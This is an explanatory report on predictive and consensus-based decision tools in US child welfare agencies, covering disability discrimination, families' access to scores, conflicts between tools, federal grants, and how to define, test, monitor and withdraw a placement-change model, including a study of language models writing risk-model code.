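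The Justice Department (2024) found that Arizona's child welfare agency discriminates against parents with disabilities. It said concerns about one mother rested on "stereotypes and speculation, not specific things the mother did," which suggests the standard the county might have to meet. The finding was about people's judgments rather than a model, but the points a model assigns for a diagnosis are based on how other people with similar records have fared. A parent could argue that this is the same kind of generalization. The county could reply that the diagnosis is one fact among many and that a person makes the decision. That reply is weaker for families under the high-risk protocol, where the default is to investigate.

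The two federal laws that matter most here are Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers state and local agencies, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services updated its Section 504 rules, effective July 8, 2024. They include a section on child welfare that bars decisions based on stereotypes or generalizations about parents with disabilities. States have challenged the updated rules in court, so an agency should confirm which parts remain in force.

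An agency can look for this kind of discrimination by comparing error rates for parents with and without a disability. The comparison will be incomplete, because the agency knows mainly about disabilities that public services have recorded.

### What families can see and correct

Allegheny doesn't let families or their lawyers see scores. Frank recalled that when a judge demanded to know a family's score, the county resisted, saying it didn't want the number to influence the proceeding. Some of Frank's clients have asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance, and she couldn't tell them.

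The county is right that a hotline score shouldn't affect a custody ruling, which ought to depend on evidence about the child. Its director, Erin Dalton, says that by then there are lawyers on both sides and a judge. But most investigations never reach a judge, and a parent may reasonably want to know what led to the investigation. Dalton also worries that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need. That is a serious concern, but if using a service can raise a family's score, hiding the score only keeps parents from finding out. Her concern therefore supports changing the model at least as much as it supports hiding the scores.

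Other agencies made different choices, as the Pulitzer Center page reports from 2022:

| Agency | Policy on scores in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Doesn't share them |
| Oregon | Didn't share them |
| Douglas County, Colorado | Would share them on request |
| Larimer County, Colorado | Planned to share them if it kept the tool |

Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer, called it "unethical not to share the score with families." A right to ask for the score helps only parents who know it exists. According to the ACLU of Washington, most if not all agencies that use these models don't tell investigated families the tool's results, so parents can't challenge them.

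Telling families only their score wouldn't help them much. A mother who learns that she scored 17 can't tell whether the county confused her with another woman of the same name. She would need to see the records behind the score and have a way to get an error fixed and the score recalculated. The fault that gave Allegheny's screeners wrong scores lasted more than two years, and families had no way to notice it. A point scale is easier to explain because a worker can go through the form with the parent and show where each point came from.

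A family usually learns of a hotline report only after the screener has decided to investigate, so correcting an error in the family's records comes too late to prevent the investigator's visit. The correction can still affect later decisions. If a father shows during the investigation that an arrest on his record belongs to his cousin, the agency can correct his risk level before it decides whether to open a case, and the mistake won't count against him if someone calls again.

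State AI laws might eventually require more disclosure. In 2023 the ACLU of Washington was promoting a state bill, SB 5356, that would have banned discrimination by algorithm and required government agencies to disclose their automated decision systems. Colorado passed a general AI act in 2024 that required notice and a chance to appeal certain important decisions. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, while they planned further changes, so counties there would need to check which version now applies. It also isn't obvious that the act covers a decision to investigate a family, because its list of covered decisions includes things like jobs, loans, housing and "essential government services," and an investigation may not count as a service.

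## Why an agency's tools rarely form one system

The main tools differ in what staff use them to decide, and in almost every other respect as well.

| Milestone and tool | Question | Kind | Target outcome and horizon | Data | User | Override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: SDM hotline tools (California) | Does the call meet the criteria for a visit? | Consensus-based | None; the present | Caller's account, some history | Screener | Listed exceptions, in either direction |
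| Screening: AFST (Allegheny) | How likely is removal? | Predictive model | Court-ordered removal within 2 years | Linked county records | Screener | A supervisor can override a default |
| Investigation: Los Angeles model | Which open cases need extra support? | Predictive model | Foster care entry within 24 months | Child welfare records | Supervisor | None needed; the extra steps are optional |
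| Investigation and removal: SDM safety assessment | Is a child in danger now? | Consensus-based | None; the present | What the investigator sees and hears | Investigator | The finding follows a fixed rule |
| Opening or closing a case: SDM risk assessment (California) | Will the family come to the agency's attention again? | Actuarial | New alleged maltreatment within 12 to 24 months | Records and the worker's answers | Investigator | The level can go up, not down |
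| Placement: CANS rules (Wisconsin) | What level of care does the child need? | Consensus-based | None; current needs | Ratings of the child | Caseworker | The result only informs the decision |
| Reunification: SDM reassessment (California) | Can the child go home? | Mixed | None; the present | Earlier risk level, visits, safety | Caseworker | The risk level can go up or down |

Some of this variety is sensible, since an investigator deciding where a baby will sleep tonight has no use for a two-year forecast. Problems arise when two tools cover the same family at about the same time. Allegheny County Department of Human Services groups the AFST with forms that workers fill in by hand, such as SDM's, as "risk assessment tools." But the AFST predicts removal, while California's SDM scale predicts new contact with the agency, and a family can easily be likely to experience one but not the other.

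A hypothetical couple in Los Angeles County is going through a bitter divorce. The father's sister has called the hotline four times in two years, and each investigation found nothing. After a fifth call, the investigator finds the children safe. The earlier investigations help raise the family's SDM risk level to "high," which is reasonable because a sixth call is quite likely. California's rules then recommend referring the family to services or opening a case. The county's own model estimates the chance of entry into foster care, which is low here, so the supervisor sees no "enhanced support" label. Both predictions may be accurate, but the worker still has to decide whether this family needs a caseworker.

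Conflicts like this could be common. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 families. Its risk scale rates 350 of them high or very high, its model labels 100, and 70 families are in both groups. Then 30 families have the label but a lower risk level, and 280 have a high or very high level but no label, so the tools conflict for 310 families. Most of these conflicts come from where the agency set its cutoffs, not from the tools' accuracy. With cutoffs at 35 percent and 10 percent, 250 families would be rated high or very high without getting the label even if both tools ranked families identically. The agency could deal with those 250 by writing down what each combination of risk level and label means.

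A change to one tool also affects the results of the next. With the invented risk scale from the section on longer-term risk, 700 of 2,000 investigated families (35 percent) were at high or very high risk. If the hotline began screening out half of the families who would have scored "low," investigators would see 1,750 families, and the same 700 would make up 40 percent of them. No child would be in more danger, but a manager who watched only the risk levels might think so.

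### What researchers have studied

The research, like the tools, covers some decisions more than others. In the 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues, 28 of the 50 publications dealt with the risk of future maltreatment, 15 with placement recommendations, 5 with what makes a placement successful and 2 with matching. The review had no category for reunification.

Only 27 of the publications described an actual system (15 for risk, 11 for placement and 1 for matching), and the rest were proposals. Placement tools started early, with the program PLACECON in 1986. But risk assessment became popular and money was short, so resources went into regression models instead, especially after 1995, when states began to computerize their records. Just two publications used facts about the agency as predictors, and one used facts about the caseworker.

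Publication counts don't measure how widely tools are used. A model that nobody adopted may have more papers about it than a form that thirty counties fill in every day. Later reviews have mostly covered risk in more depth. The 2025 meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, for example, contains a good deal of evidence on how accurately risk tools predict but none on how they fit with other tools. In 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare programs, published a brief covering a wider range of uses, but its purpose was to promote predictive models.

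Estimates of how many agencies use such models vary. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 ACLU survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics and 11 were using it. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting in December 2025, and that only four of their states had counties that used predictive risk models. The attendees weren't a random sample, and one of the four states was Oregon, which dropped its hotline model in 2022.

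### Do agencies really lack a framework?

Chor and colleagues say that agencies rarely develop a coordinated framework for their decision-support algorithms, based on the 2020 review and a handful of examples. The review found a wide range of algorithms at different milestones, but it covered publications, not agencies' internal plans. It would have missed a county's plan for how its tools fit together if the plan appeared only in a staff manual. A better test would be to ask a random sample of agencies for a list of their tools and any written rule for what to do when two of them conflict.

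SDM is a partial exception. One organization develops its assessments, and some use the results of others. In California, the worker combines the safety finding with the risk level to get a recommendation on whether to open a case, and the same risk level is the starting point for the reunification reassessment months later. SDM coordinates assessments across much of a case, and many states use at least part of it.

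SDM is weaker on placement, because its risk level describes a whole household. California has replaced one SDM module with CANS, which rates the individual child. This may well be an improvement, but the state now has to make two developers' tools work together. For example, the SDM reunification reassessment has no place for a CANS rating, so if a girl's ratings show that she now needs far more care than her mother can give, the worker has to bring that into the decision some other way.

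Idaho planned to launch a pilot of a joint approach in January 2026, using a predictive model and three modules, StateScoop reported. One module gives hotline workers a risk score, another shows supervisors scores and case histories, and the third maps family relationships. If hotline workers and supervisors see scores built on the same definitions, they should at least be able to tell why a score has changed. But none of the modules covers placement or reunification.

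The claim seems about right for a case as a whole, but too strong for the part between the hotline and the decision to open a case, where SDM already connects several decisions. The seven-step procedure that Chor and colleagues propose as a remedy begins by choosing a single decision to improve, so an agency could follow it carefully for five decisions and end up with five good models that don't fit together.

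### Why agencies add tools one at a time

Chor and colleagues think agencies often concentrate on one decision because of local interests or outside demands, such as a lawsuit, a new law or a consent decree (a court-approved settlement that binds the agency). This is plausible for court orders but has little support. Their examples are a federal law and models in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and they don't trace any of the models to a court. The disability complaints about the AFST, Allegheny County's hotline model, are a milder case of legal pressure on a single tool. Even if the complaints succeeded, the county might have to fix that model but could leave its other tools alone.

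The Family First Prevention Services Act lets states use federal money for services to children at "imminent risk" of foster care, among others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026). Chor and colleagues say the law draws agencies' attention to the early decisions in a case. To spend the money, a state has to decide which children qualify, which adds another classification to the ones it already makes.

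The word "imminent" can also cause confusion. In an SDM safety assessment, "imminent" danger can mean removal the same day, whereas the Act's prevention services are for children at "imminent risk" of foster care who can stay at home while the family gets help. A worker could therefore correctly record that a child is in no imminent danger but is at imminent risk of foster care. The Act also requires a separate assessment for residential treatment, so it has created two new assessments at opposite ends of the case without requiring agencies to connect them.

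In Los Angeles County, SDM's risk scale, Project AURA and the current model came from three different developers, and each had a different target outcome. There were reasons for each choice, but a supervisor who worked there throughout would have had to learn three meanings of "high risk."

Funding can have a similar effect. Saxena and Guha point out that agencies depend on federal and philanthropic money, and that more grants are open to those that invest in innovative programs. That probably makes it easier to fund a new model than to make two old forms consistent. Federal foster care money also comes with eligibility rules, including an income test for the home the child was removed from. In an average month of fiscal 2024, only a third of children in foster care received a payment supported by the main federal program, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies therefore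 have to classify the same children differently for casework and for accounting.

Even a well-funded agency with a single developer couldn't use one model throughout a case, because the agency learns more about the family as the case goes on. Chor and colleagues give the example of an agency that wants help planning a child's level of care within 30 days of removal. If caseworkers will see the prediction on day 20, the developers must train the model on children who had been in care for 20 days, using only what the agency knew by then. A hotline model can't use what the agency learns after the call. An agency can share definitions and records between milestones, but it needs a separate model for each decision.

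The last cause is divided control. In some states, counties run child welfare services while the state sets policy and oversees them. In Pennsylvania, for instance, Allegheny County uses a model at the hotline, while Northampton County tested one for supervisors. A family that moved between them could encounter a different tool at a different point in its case, under the same state law. Local control does help researchers, who can learn from counties that do things differently.

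### Working with several tools at once

Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* draws on two years of observation at one agency. It was apparently the midwestern agency, probably in Wisconsin, where CANS determined foster parents' pay. Saxena and Guha studied how the tools as a group affected professional practice, office procedures and decisions about families, whereas an earlier study there had covered how staff used each tool.

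The researchers found that caseworkers, under the usual pressure of time and money, had to collect information for the algorithms and then do extra "repair work" when a tool disrupted a procedure or a decision. They also concluded that problems with the tools made decisions less consistent, although agencies usually want the tools to make decisions more consistent.

The earlier study's findings on CANS show how this could happen. Suppose a boy in foster care has stopped getting into fights. Seven Essential Ingredients, the tool that the agency's teams used to discuss a child's progress, would show him doing better. But if his caseworker had kept his CANS scores high so that his foster parents wouldn't lose money, CANS would show no improvement. A new caseworker taking over the file would have to work out which account to believe, probably by phoning the previous caseworker.

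Saxena and Guha are more positive about a simple tool built around caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma. They say it led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. That investment matters because agencies often adopt algorithms to save money. The claim about outcomes needs more support, since the study observed only one agency and nobody compared similar families with and without the tool. The study is stronger evidence that combining tools creates work, although it can't show how many hours that work takes or how often it changes what happens to a child.

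### Federal support for predictive models

The federal government began to promote these models much more actively in late 2025. President Trump's executive order of November 13, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Department of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI within 180 days. The order's three stated purposes are recruiting and keeping caregivers, matching them with children, and directing federal money to where it does the most good; they do not include screening hotline calls.

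ACF went further in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief on predictive risk modeling. According to ACF's web page, the brief is dated March 5, 2026, and followed a meeting with agencies and others in December 2025. When ACF later announced a grant program, it dated both a year earlier. That looks like a mistake, because StateScoop covered the meeting in December 2025, and ACF (2026) lists the meeting and the brief among the steps it took after the executive order.

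In the brief, ACF argues that the forms most agencies use are slow and prone to human error and have "minimal predictive accuracy," while automated models are more accurate and consistent and take far less work. Models do save work, since a computer can score every open case overnight. But "minimal" understates the accuracy of the forms. Zhu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.66 for actuarial tools, which is modest, though lower than the AFST's or the Los Angeles model's. These figures come from different families and different target outcomes, so they can't show how much better the models are. A model also can't replace a safety assessment, because no database contains what the investigator saw in the home that day.

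ACF lists seven uses for predictive analytics, including hotline screening, oversight of investigations, staffing, and matching children with caregivers. It says that uses "include or could include" these seven, so it is hard to tell which are established practice and which are only ideas. The evidence is much better for hotline and investigation scores, which have been tested in randomized trials, than for the matching tools described earlier, which have not.

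ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which excluded the counties that have most of the experience, although a state could bring in a partner. In August, ACF chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation from 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on placements, permanency or paperwork.

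### A joint plan or more single tools?

Parts of the grant program encourage coordination, but it does not require a plan covering all of an agency's tools. ACF says it is particularly interested in projects that combine predictive analytics with existing risk and safety tools. Recipients must explain how they will set and review thresholds, allow for overrides and fit the model into current practice. Most of the suggested projects, however, deal with one decision or task. An award of $600,000 over three years, or $200,000 a year, might pay for one model but probably not for rethinking every form from the hotline to reunification.

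*DCS to receive grant from ACF* (Indiana Department of Child Services, 2026) illustrates the likely result. The state will develop models suited to local data, train staff, set up governance, consult communities and evaluate the outcome. These plans are sensible for a model, but the announcement doesn't mention the assessments Indiana's caseworkers already use.

Outside the grants, ACF also matches 50 percent of certain state costs. Its *Clarifying Duplication in Modular Modernization, Replacement, and Data Readiness Efforts* (2026), a memo on state case-management systems, encourages states to build shared components and reliable records that several programs can use. It also warns against paying for two automated functions that do substantially the same job for the same users or families without a plan to combine them or retire one. A state that ran a predictive model alongside a computerized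 risk scale might have to explain why it needed both. However, the memo creates no new requirements, and because it's about software, a supervisor could still get opposite advice from two tools that use the same reliable records.

Federal goals could do more to connect the tools. The grants support A Home for Every Child, an ACF initiative that aims for at least one available foster home for each child who needs one. A state can improve that ratio by preventing removals, recruiting foster parents or returning children home sooner, so its managers have a reason to look at the whole case. They could also improve it by leaving children in dangerous homes. The executive order partly guards against this by calling for an annual scorecard that covers injuries and deaths as well as unnecessary entries into care, placement breakdowns and time in care.

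Federal policy so far seems likely to produce more standalone tools that draw on better shared data. Erin Dalton, Allegheny's director, would see that as progress. She told StateScoop that states hold back because they fear their data is poor, but that in her experience the ability to share data between agencies matters more than data quality.

Other supporters care more about speed than coordination. AEI's *What Trump's Executive Order on Foster Care Gets Wrong and Right*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, welcomes the order's language on predictive analytics after years of what it considers unfair attacks. FREOPP (2026) says the case for these tools is "no longer purely theoretical" and cites the 23 percent fall in deaths and near-deaths reported for Los Angeles. *FAQ Predictive Risk Model*, an advocates' question-and-answer sheet on the North Carolina General Assembly's website,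 responds to the objection that agencies should simply hire more caseworkers by saying that even the best-trained staff can act only on the information they have.

That reply is weaker for an agency with several tools, since its staff may have more information than they have time to reconcile. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, says in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that a model can be useful but won't fix everything that leads to poor decisions, especially during a workforce crisis. Children's Rights, an advocacy group, complains in *The Administration's new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question* that the order gives little detail about how its reforms will be funded or carried out. A United Nations report described by StateScoop makes a more basic objection, that tools built on data and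 surveillance can harm poor and minority families most. Better coordination wouldn't prevent that harm, and could increase it if one flawed record counted against a family at every milestone.

ACF's terms leave some doubt about how grantees can check for bias. Applicants must describe their experience in reducing it, but to the extent the law allows, ACF bars them from spending grant money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. A state that wants to compare its model's errors by race should get a clear answer from ACF before budgeting for the work.

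Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) recommends starting with the decision an agency wants to improve rather than the model it could build, which is advice both sides could accept. Mathematica is a contractor in this field and would benefit from more such projects, but one of its examples is a use that doesn't add another score to a family's file. Arizona used predictive modeling to study how different responses to reports might affect children and families and then directed its prevention work toward substance-exposed newborns and families with domestic violence.

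Missouri has an unusually good opportunity to plan its tools together. It is reviewing its risk scale with Evident Change and expects to choose a new one in early 2027, a few months into its federal pilot. If the pilot also includes a model that scores families' risk, the state could test the scale and the model on the same past cases, decide which one each worker should see, and write a rule for when their results differ. If separate teams do the work, caseworkers could get a new scale and a new model in the same year, with no guidance on which to follow.

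## Scoping, testing and monitoring a new tool

An agency adding a tool has to decide exactly what the tool should predict, then find out whether it helps anyone. StateScoop reported that the ten agencies with federal grants were due to start their pilots on September 30, 2026. So several are probably making these choices now.

Chor and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. In their example, an agency lists the 100 foster children most likely to change placement within six months, and updates the list on the first of every month. Caseworkers use it to decide which children to refer to a program that tries to prevent placement changes. Illinois has such a program, but it can't serve every child who might need it.

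| Step | Choice in the example | Common error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the decision | Which 100 children to refer each month | Building a general "risk" model | Caseworkers get a score and don't know what to do with it |
| 2. Check the data | Dated placement and assessment records | Relying on records that arrive late | Live records lack recent moves that old files include |
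| 3. Formulate | A move within six months | Counting every departure as a move | Children who went home count as failures |
| 4. Develop | Train on earlier months, test on later ones | Using facts recorded after the prediction date | Excellent test results, then poor ones in live use |
| 5. Select | The most movers among the top 100 | Choosing the model with the highest AUC | A simple rule finds as many movers |
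| 6. Run a field trial | Give the list to some offices and not others | Treating accuracy as proof of benefit | The predictions are right, but children move as often as before |
| 7. Monitor | Check inputs, accuracy and referrals | Leaving the model alone after launch | The list slowly gets worse and nobody notices |

### Choosing the decision and checking the data

The decision a tool supports determines much of its design. The agency refers children monthly and has 100 places, so it needs a monthly list of 100 names. Before building anything, it should ask caseworkers, foster parents and young people what could go wrong. For instance, if managers judge staff by how often children move, a caseworker might leave a girl in a bad foster home to avoid another move.

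The agency also needs to know what its records will contain on the first of the month. If caseworkers enter moves two weeks late, a boy who moved on January 25 would still appear in his old home on February 1, and the model would miss his latest move. The historical files wouldn't reveal this, because caseworkers have since entered the missing moves. Analysts can find the problem by comparing the date of each move with the date a caseworker entered it.

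### Defining a move

The target outcome is 1 if the child moves at least once in the next six months and 0 otherwise. The agency still has to define a move. North Carolina's Department of Health and Human Services (NCDHHS) tells counties not to count a return to parents, an adoption or a guardianship as a move.

Children also move for different reasons. James, in *Why Do Foster Care Placements Disrupt?*, found that only 20 percent of placement changes were related to the child's behavior. A program that coaches foster parents in handling tantrums can't do much about a move that the agency makes to reunite siblings. A model trained on all moves could fill the list with children the program can't help. The agency could count only behavior-related moves if caseworkers record the reasons reliably.

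Each child has a new row in the data for every month in foster care. These are three of the rows for a girl whose only move that year was on April 10:

| Date of row | Moves in the past year | Label: a move in the next six months? |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 0 | 1 |
| April 1 | 0 | 1 |
| May 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows let the model learn how risk changes with a child's history. But twelve rows about one girl carry much less information than one row for each of twelve children. If analysts split the rows at random, her March row may go into the training data and her April row into the test data, which makes the test too easy. The first version of the AFST had a similar problem with siblings.

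The agency wants to know each child's chance of moving without the program, but some children in the old records were already in it. If the program worked, those children stayed where they were, and a model would learn that children like them are at low risk. It would then leave similar children off the list, and they would miss the help that had kept the earlier ones in place.

### Do language models choose the right target?

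An analyst may now ask a language model to write the code for a risk model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, November 2026) tested whether language models deal with this problem. Zhang and Coston gave synthetic hotline records, patterned on Allegheny County's, to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To inform screening decisions, they asked each model for code to predict which children would be reported again within six months.

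In those records, families whose calls the hotline had screened in received services, which made another report less likely. A screener needs to know the chance of another report if the hotline closes the call. The table shows how often the code was written to estimate that chance.

| Guidance added to the request | Six models tested in August | Five newer models tested in September |
|---|---|---|
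| None | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 (23%) |
| A plain account of how screening affects outcomes and how staff will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| The exact target, the main assumption and the method | 99% | 100% |

Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, although GPT-6 Astra's explanations mentioned the problem 28 times. Of the 150 responses from all five newer models, 86 mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code. Of those, 63 had a warning in the explanation that the code didn't estimate risk without intervention.

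I wouldn't call all of those 86 responses mistakes, because the request asked for a prediction of recorded re-reports and a clear warning gives the analyst a chance to correct it. But an agency that ran the code without reading the explanation would rank families by the wrong risk.

Zhang and Coston read the code without running it, so they don't know how much worse the rankings would be. (A language model did most of the scoring, and on this question it agreed with a researcher on 104 of 105 sample responses from the newer models.) The synthetic data also exaggerated the problem. In that data, screening in a call reduced re-reports by 20 percentage points, compared with an estimated 10 in the real records.

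The usual fix is to train only on calls that the hotline screened out. This assumes that the records contain everything that both influenced the screeners and affects the risk of another report. But screeners also hear the caller, and may close a call because of something reassuring that isn't recorded. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to use this method, only 54 of 150 child welfare responses named any such assumption. An agency should therefore write down the target itself, and have someone check which rows the code uses for training.

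### Training on the past and testing on the future

For the placement list, analysts might give the model each child's number of moves over the past 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, along with assessments and treatment history. Every input must be something the agency would have known on the row's date. Analysts call the use of later information leakage.

Suppose the girl who moved in April does badly in her new home, and in May her caseworker raises her ratings for anger and depression. If the software overwrites the old ratings, her January row will contain the May ratings. The model will seem to predict her move from ratings that partly resulted from it. In live use it won't have those ratings, and its accuracy will fall. One warning sign is an input that predicts moves far better than caseworkers would expect. The agency can prevent this kind of leakage by keeping a dated copy of every assessment.

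The test should also imitate live use, with the tool trained on earlier periods and tested on a later one. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for detecting changes in data, warns that random splits can overstate a model's robustness because they mix old and recent records.

The test period has to start at least six months after the last training date, because a label takes six months to complete. If the last training rows are from January 1, 2025, the analysts won't know all their labels until July 1. They can then test the model on the children in foster care on July 1 and count moves through the end of the year. The gap in Chor and colleagues' own illustration, from January 1 to June 1, is only five months, so the training labels would include moves in June that nobody could have known about on the test date.

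Analysts can repeat the test at three-month intervals across the historical data. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges such results in a grid, with a row for each training end date and a column for each test period. An agency could use the grid to see how quickly a model goes out of date and decide how often to retrain it.

### Choosing a model for 100 places

Suppose that 3,000 children are in foster homes on the test date and 600 of them will move within six months. The agency compares three ways of choosing 100 children:

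| Method | Movers on the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Most past moves | 38 | 38% | 6.3% |
| Model | 50 | 50% | 8.3% |

Even a perfect list of 100 would reach only 16.7 percent of the 600, so a recall of 8.3 percent is about half the maximum. Precision is more useful here because it measures the share of the scarce places that go to children who would otherwise move.

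The model should outperform the list based on past moves, which a caseworker could make in a spreadsheet. That simple rule has some support from England, where *Unplanned placement changes in children's homes* found more unplanned changes among children who had already moved several times. The model's advantage over the list is 12 children on a single test date, and luck could account for much of that. The agency should check that the advantage recurs on other dates before paying to build and maintain the model.

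If a program has 100 places for 3,000 children, AUC is a poor guide to how well a model picks the top 100, because it measures the ranking of all 3,000. The best model for 100 places may also not be the best for 500.

The agency should also check which groups the children on the list belong to. Suppose 400 of the 600 movers belong to one group and 200 to another, and the list includes 40 movers from the larger group and 10 from the smaller. Recall is 10 percent in the larger group and 5 percent in the smaller, so a child in the larger group who is going to move is twice as likely to be offered help as one in the smaller group. Recall is the measure to compare here as long as foster parents see the program as help rather than scrutiny.

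Another model might find 48 movers, 32 from the larger group and 16 from the smaller, with a recall of 8 percent in each. Choosing it would mean finding two fewer movers in exchange for equal recall. Chor and colleagues recommend putting such choices to caseworkers, families and managers instead of leaving them to the developers.

### Who will move and who will benefit

Even a perfect prediction of who will move wouldn't show whom the program can help. The program might reduce a boy's chance of moving from 80 to 75 percent and a girl's from 40 to 20 percent. The model ranks the boy higher, but giving places to children like the girl would prevent four times as many moves as giving them to children like the boy.

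*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by expected benefit, using five randomized trials, including ones on job training, class sizes and aid to very poor families. In most of these fields, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the relationship was noisy. Choosing people by expected benefit worked substantially better when the estimates of benefit were accurate. However, the researchers had to give their model some of the outcomes in advance to get such accurate estimates, because most of the trials hadn't collected enough information. Ranking children by risk is therefore a reasonable way to start, but it may not prioritize those who would benefit most.

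Closer evidence comes from a 700-family trial in San Diego County of KEEP, a 16-week course for foster parents and relatives. *Effects of a foster parent training intervention on placement changes* (Price, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2008) reports that children with more past placements were more likely to leave the home for a bad reason, such as a move to another foster home, and that the course reduced this extra risk. A list based on past moves might therefore select many of the children who benefit from a program like KEEP.

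The trial also shows how much the label matters. According to CrimeSolutions, children whose foster parents took the course were nearly twice as likely to leave for a good reason, such as going home, but the overall difference in bad exits wasn't significant. An agency that counted every departure as a move could have concluded that the course did harm. In *Evaluation of a foster parent training program found positive effects*, Duder praises the trial's methods but notes that it followed families for only about six and a half months, so it can't show whether the benefits lasted.

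To learn who benefits from its own program, the agency could choose 200 children a month from across the range of scores and assign the 100 places by lottery. At each level of risk, it would then compare the share of children who moved among those offered a place and those not offered one. If the program cut moves by 15 percentage points among middle-scoring children and by 2 among the highest-scoring, the agency should change whom it refers.

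The lottery would need about 360 children in each group, or nearly four months of places, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall fall from 40 to 30 percent. Comparing the effect at different levels of risk would take several times as many children. The lottery would still fill every place, but some high-risk children would miss out on help they would have received under the list.

Testing the list itself requires a different trial, in which the agency randomly chooses which offices or caseworkers receive it, much as Larimer County randomized its hotline score. The trial should compare all the children served by both groups, including those nobody referred. If children move just as often with the list, the agency can look for the reason, such as caseworkers ignoring the list or foster parents declining the help. Mathematica also recommends using a pilot to check that supervisors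 have the capacity to respond.

### Monitoring a live tool

After launch, accuracy becomes harder to measure. If only 35 of the 100 listed children move, down from 50 in testing, the model may have become worse or the program may be preventing moves. The agency can distinguish the two by assigning some places by lottery. For example, it could draw lots among the children ranked 81 to 120 for the last 20 places, then check the predictions against what happens to those who miss out.

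A tool can also receive faulty inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that Allegheny's wrong scores arose mainly because live database queries returned zero for some of the AFST's inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still close to correct, so nothing looked wrong. An agency can catch such faults by recalculating last month's scores from the full records and checking for any input with a sudden jump in zeros.

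The screeners who worked around those scores had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer workers would do as well, which is a reason to keep training staff to read the records themselves.

A gradual decline in a tool's performance is easier to miss than a broken input. *dashi* recommends deciding in advance what change will trigger maintenance and scheduling regular retraining. Someone also has to be responsible for the checks and for correcting mistakes, for instance by contacting a child who missed out on help because of an error.

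### When to revise or withdraw a tool

An agency should revise a tool when it finds a fault it can fix. If the definition of a placement move changes, the agency should relabel the data and retrain the model. If recall falls for one group of children, the agency should look for missing records or a change in how caseworkers assess that group. If caseworkers keep overriding the list for the same good reason, such as a planned move to an aunt, the model may need that information as an input. While a fault is putting the wrong children on the list, the agency should suspend the model and go back to ranking by past moves.

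Some problems justify withdrawing the tool altogether:

- After retraining, the model still finds no more movers than the simple rule. If it finds 39 and past moves find 38, its upkeep isn't worth paying for.
- A large enough field trial finds no improvement for children, and better training or more places in the program don't change that.
- Staff use the list for something it wasn't designed for. If foster parents begin to turn down children because they are on it, the list could cause the moves it predicts.
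- The program closes or changes so much that a referral no longer leads to help.
- The agency can no longer get the data, or the staff, to check whether the model works.

The agency should write these conditions down before launch, with numbers and dates. For example, it might withdraw the model if the model fails to find at least five more movers than the simple rule, on average, over four quarterly tests. Without such a standard, managers may judge the tool in the weeks after a tragedy, when one missed child can outweigh everything else they know about it.
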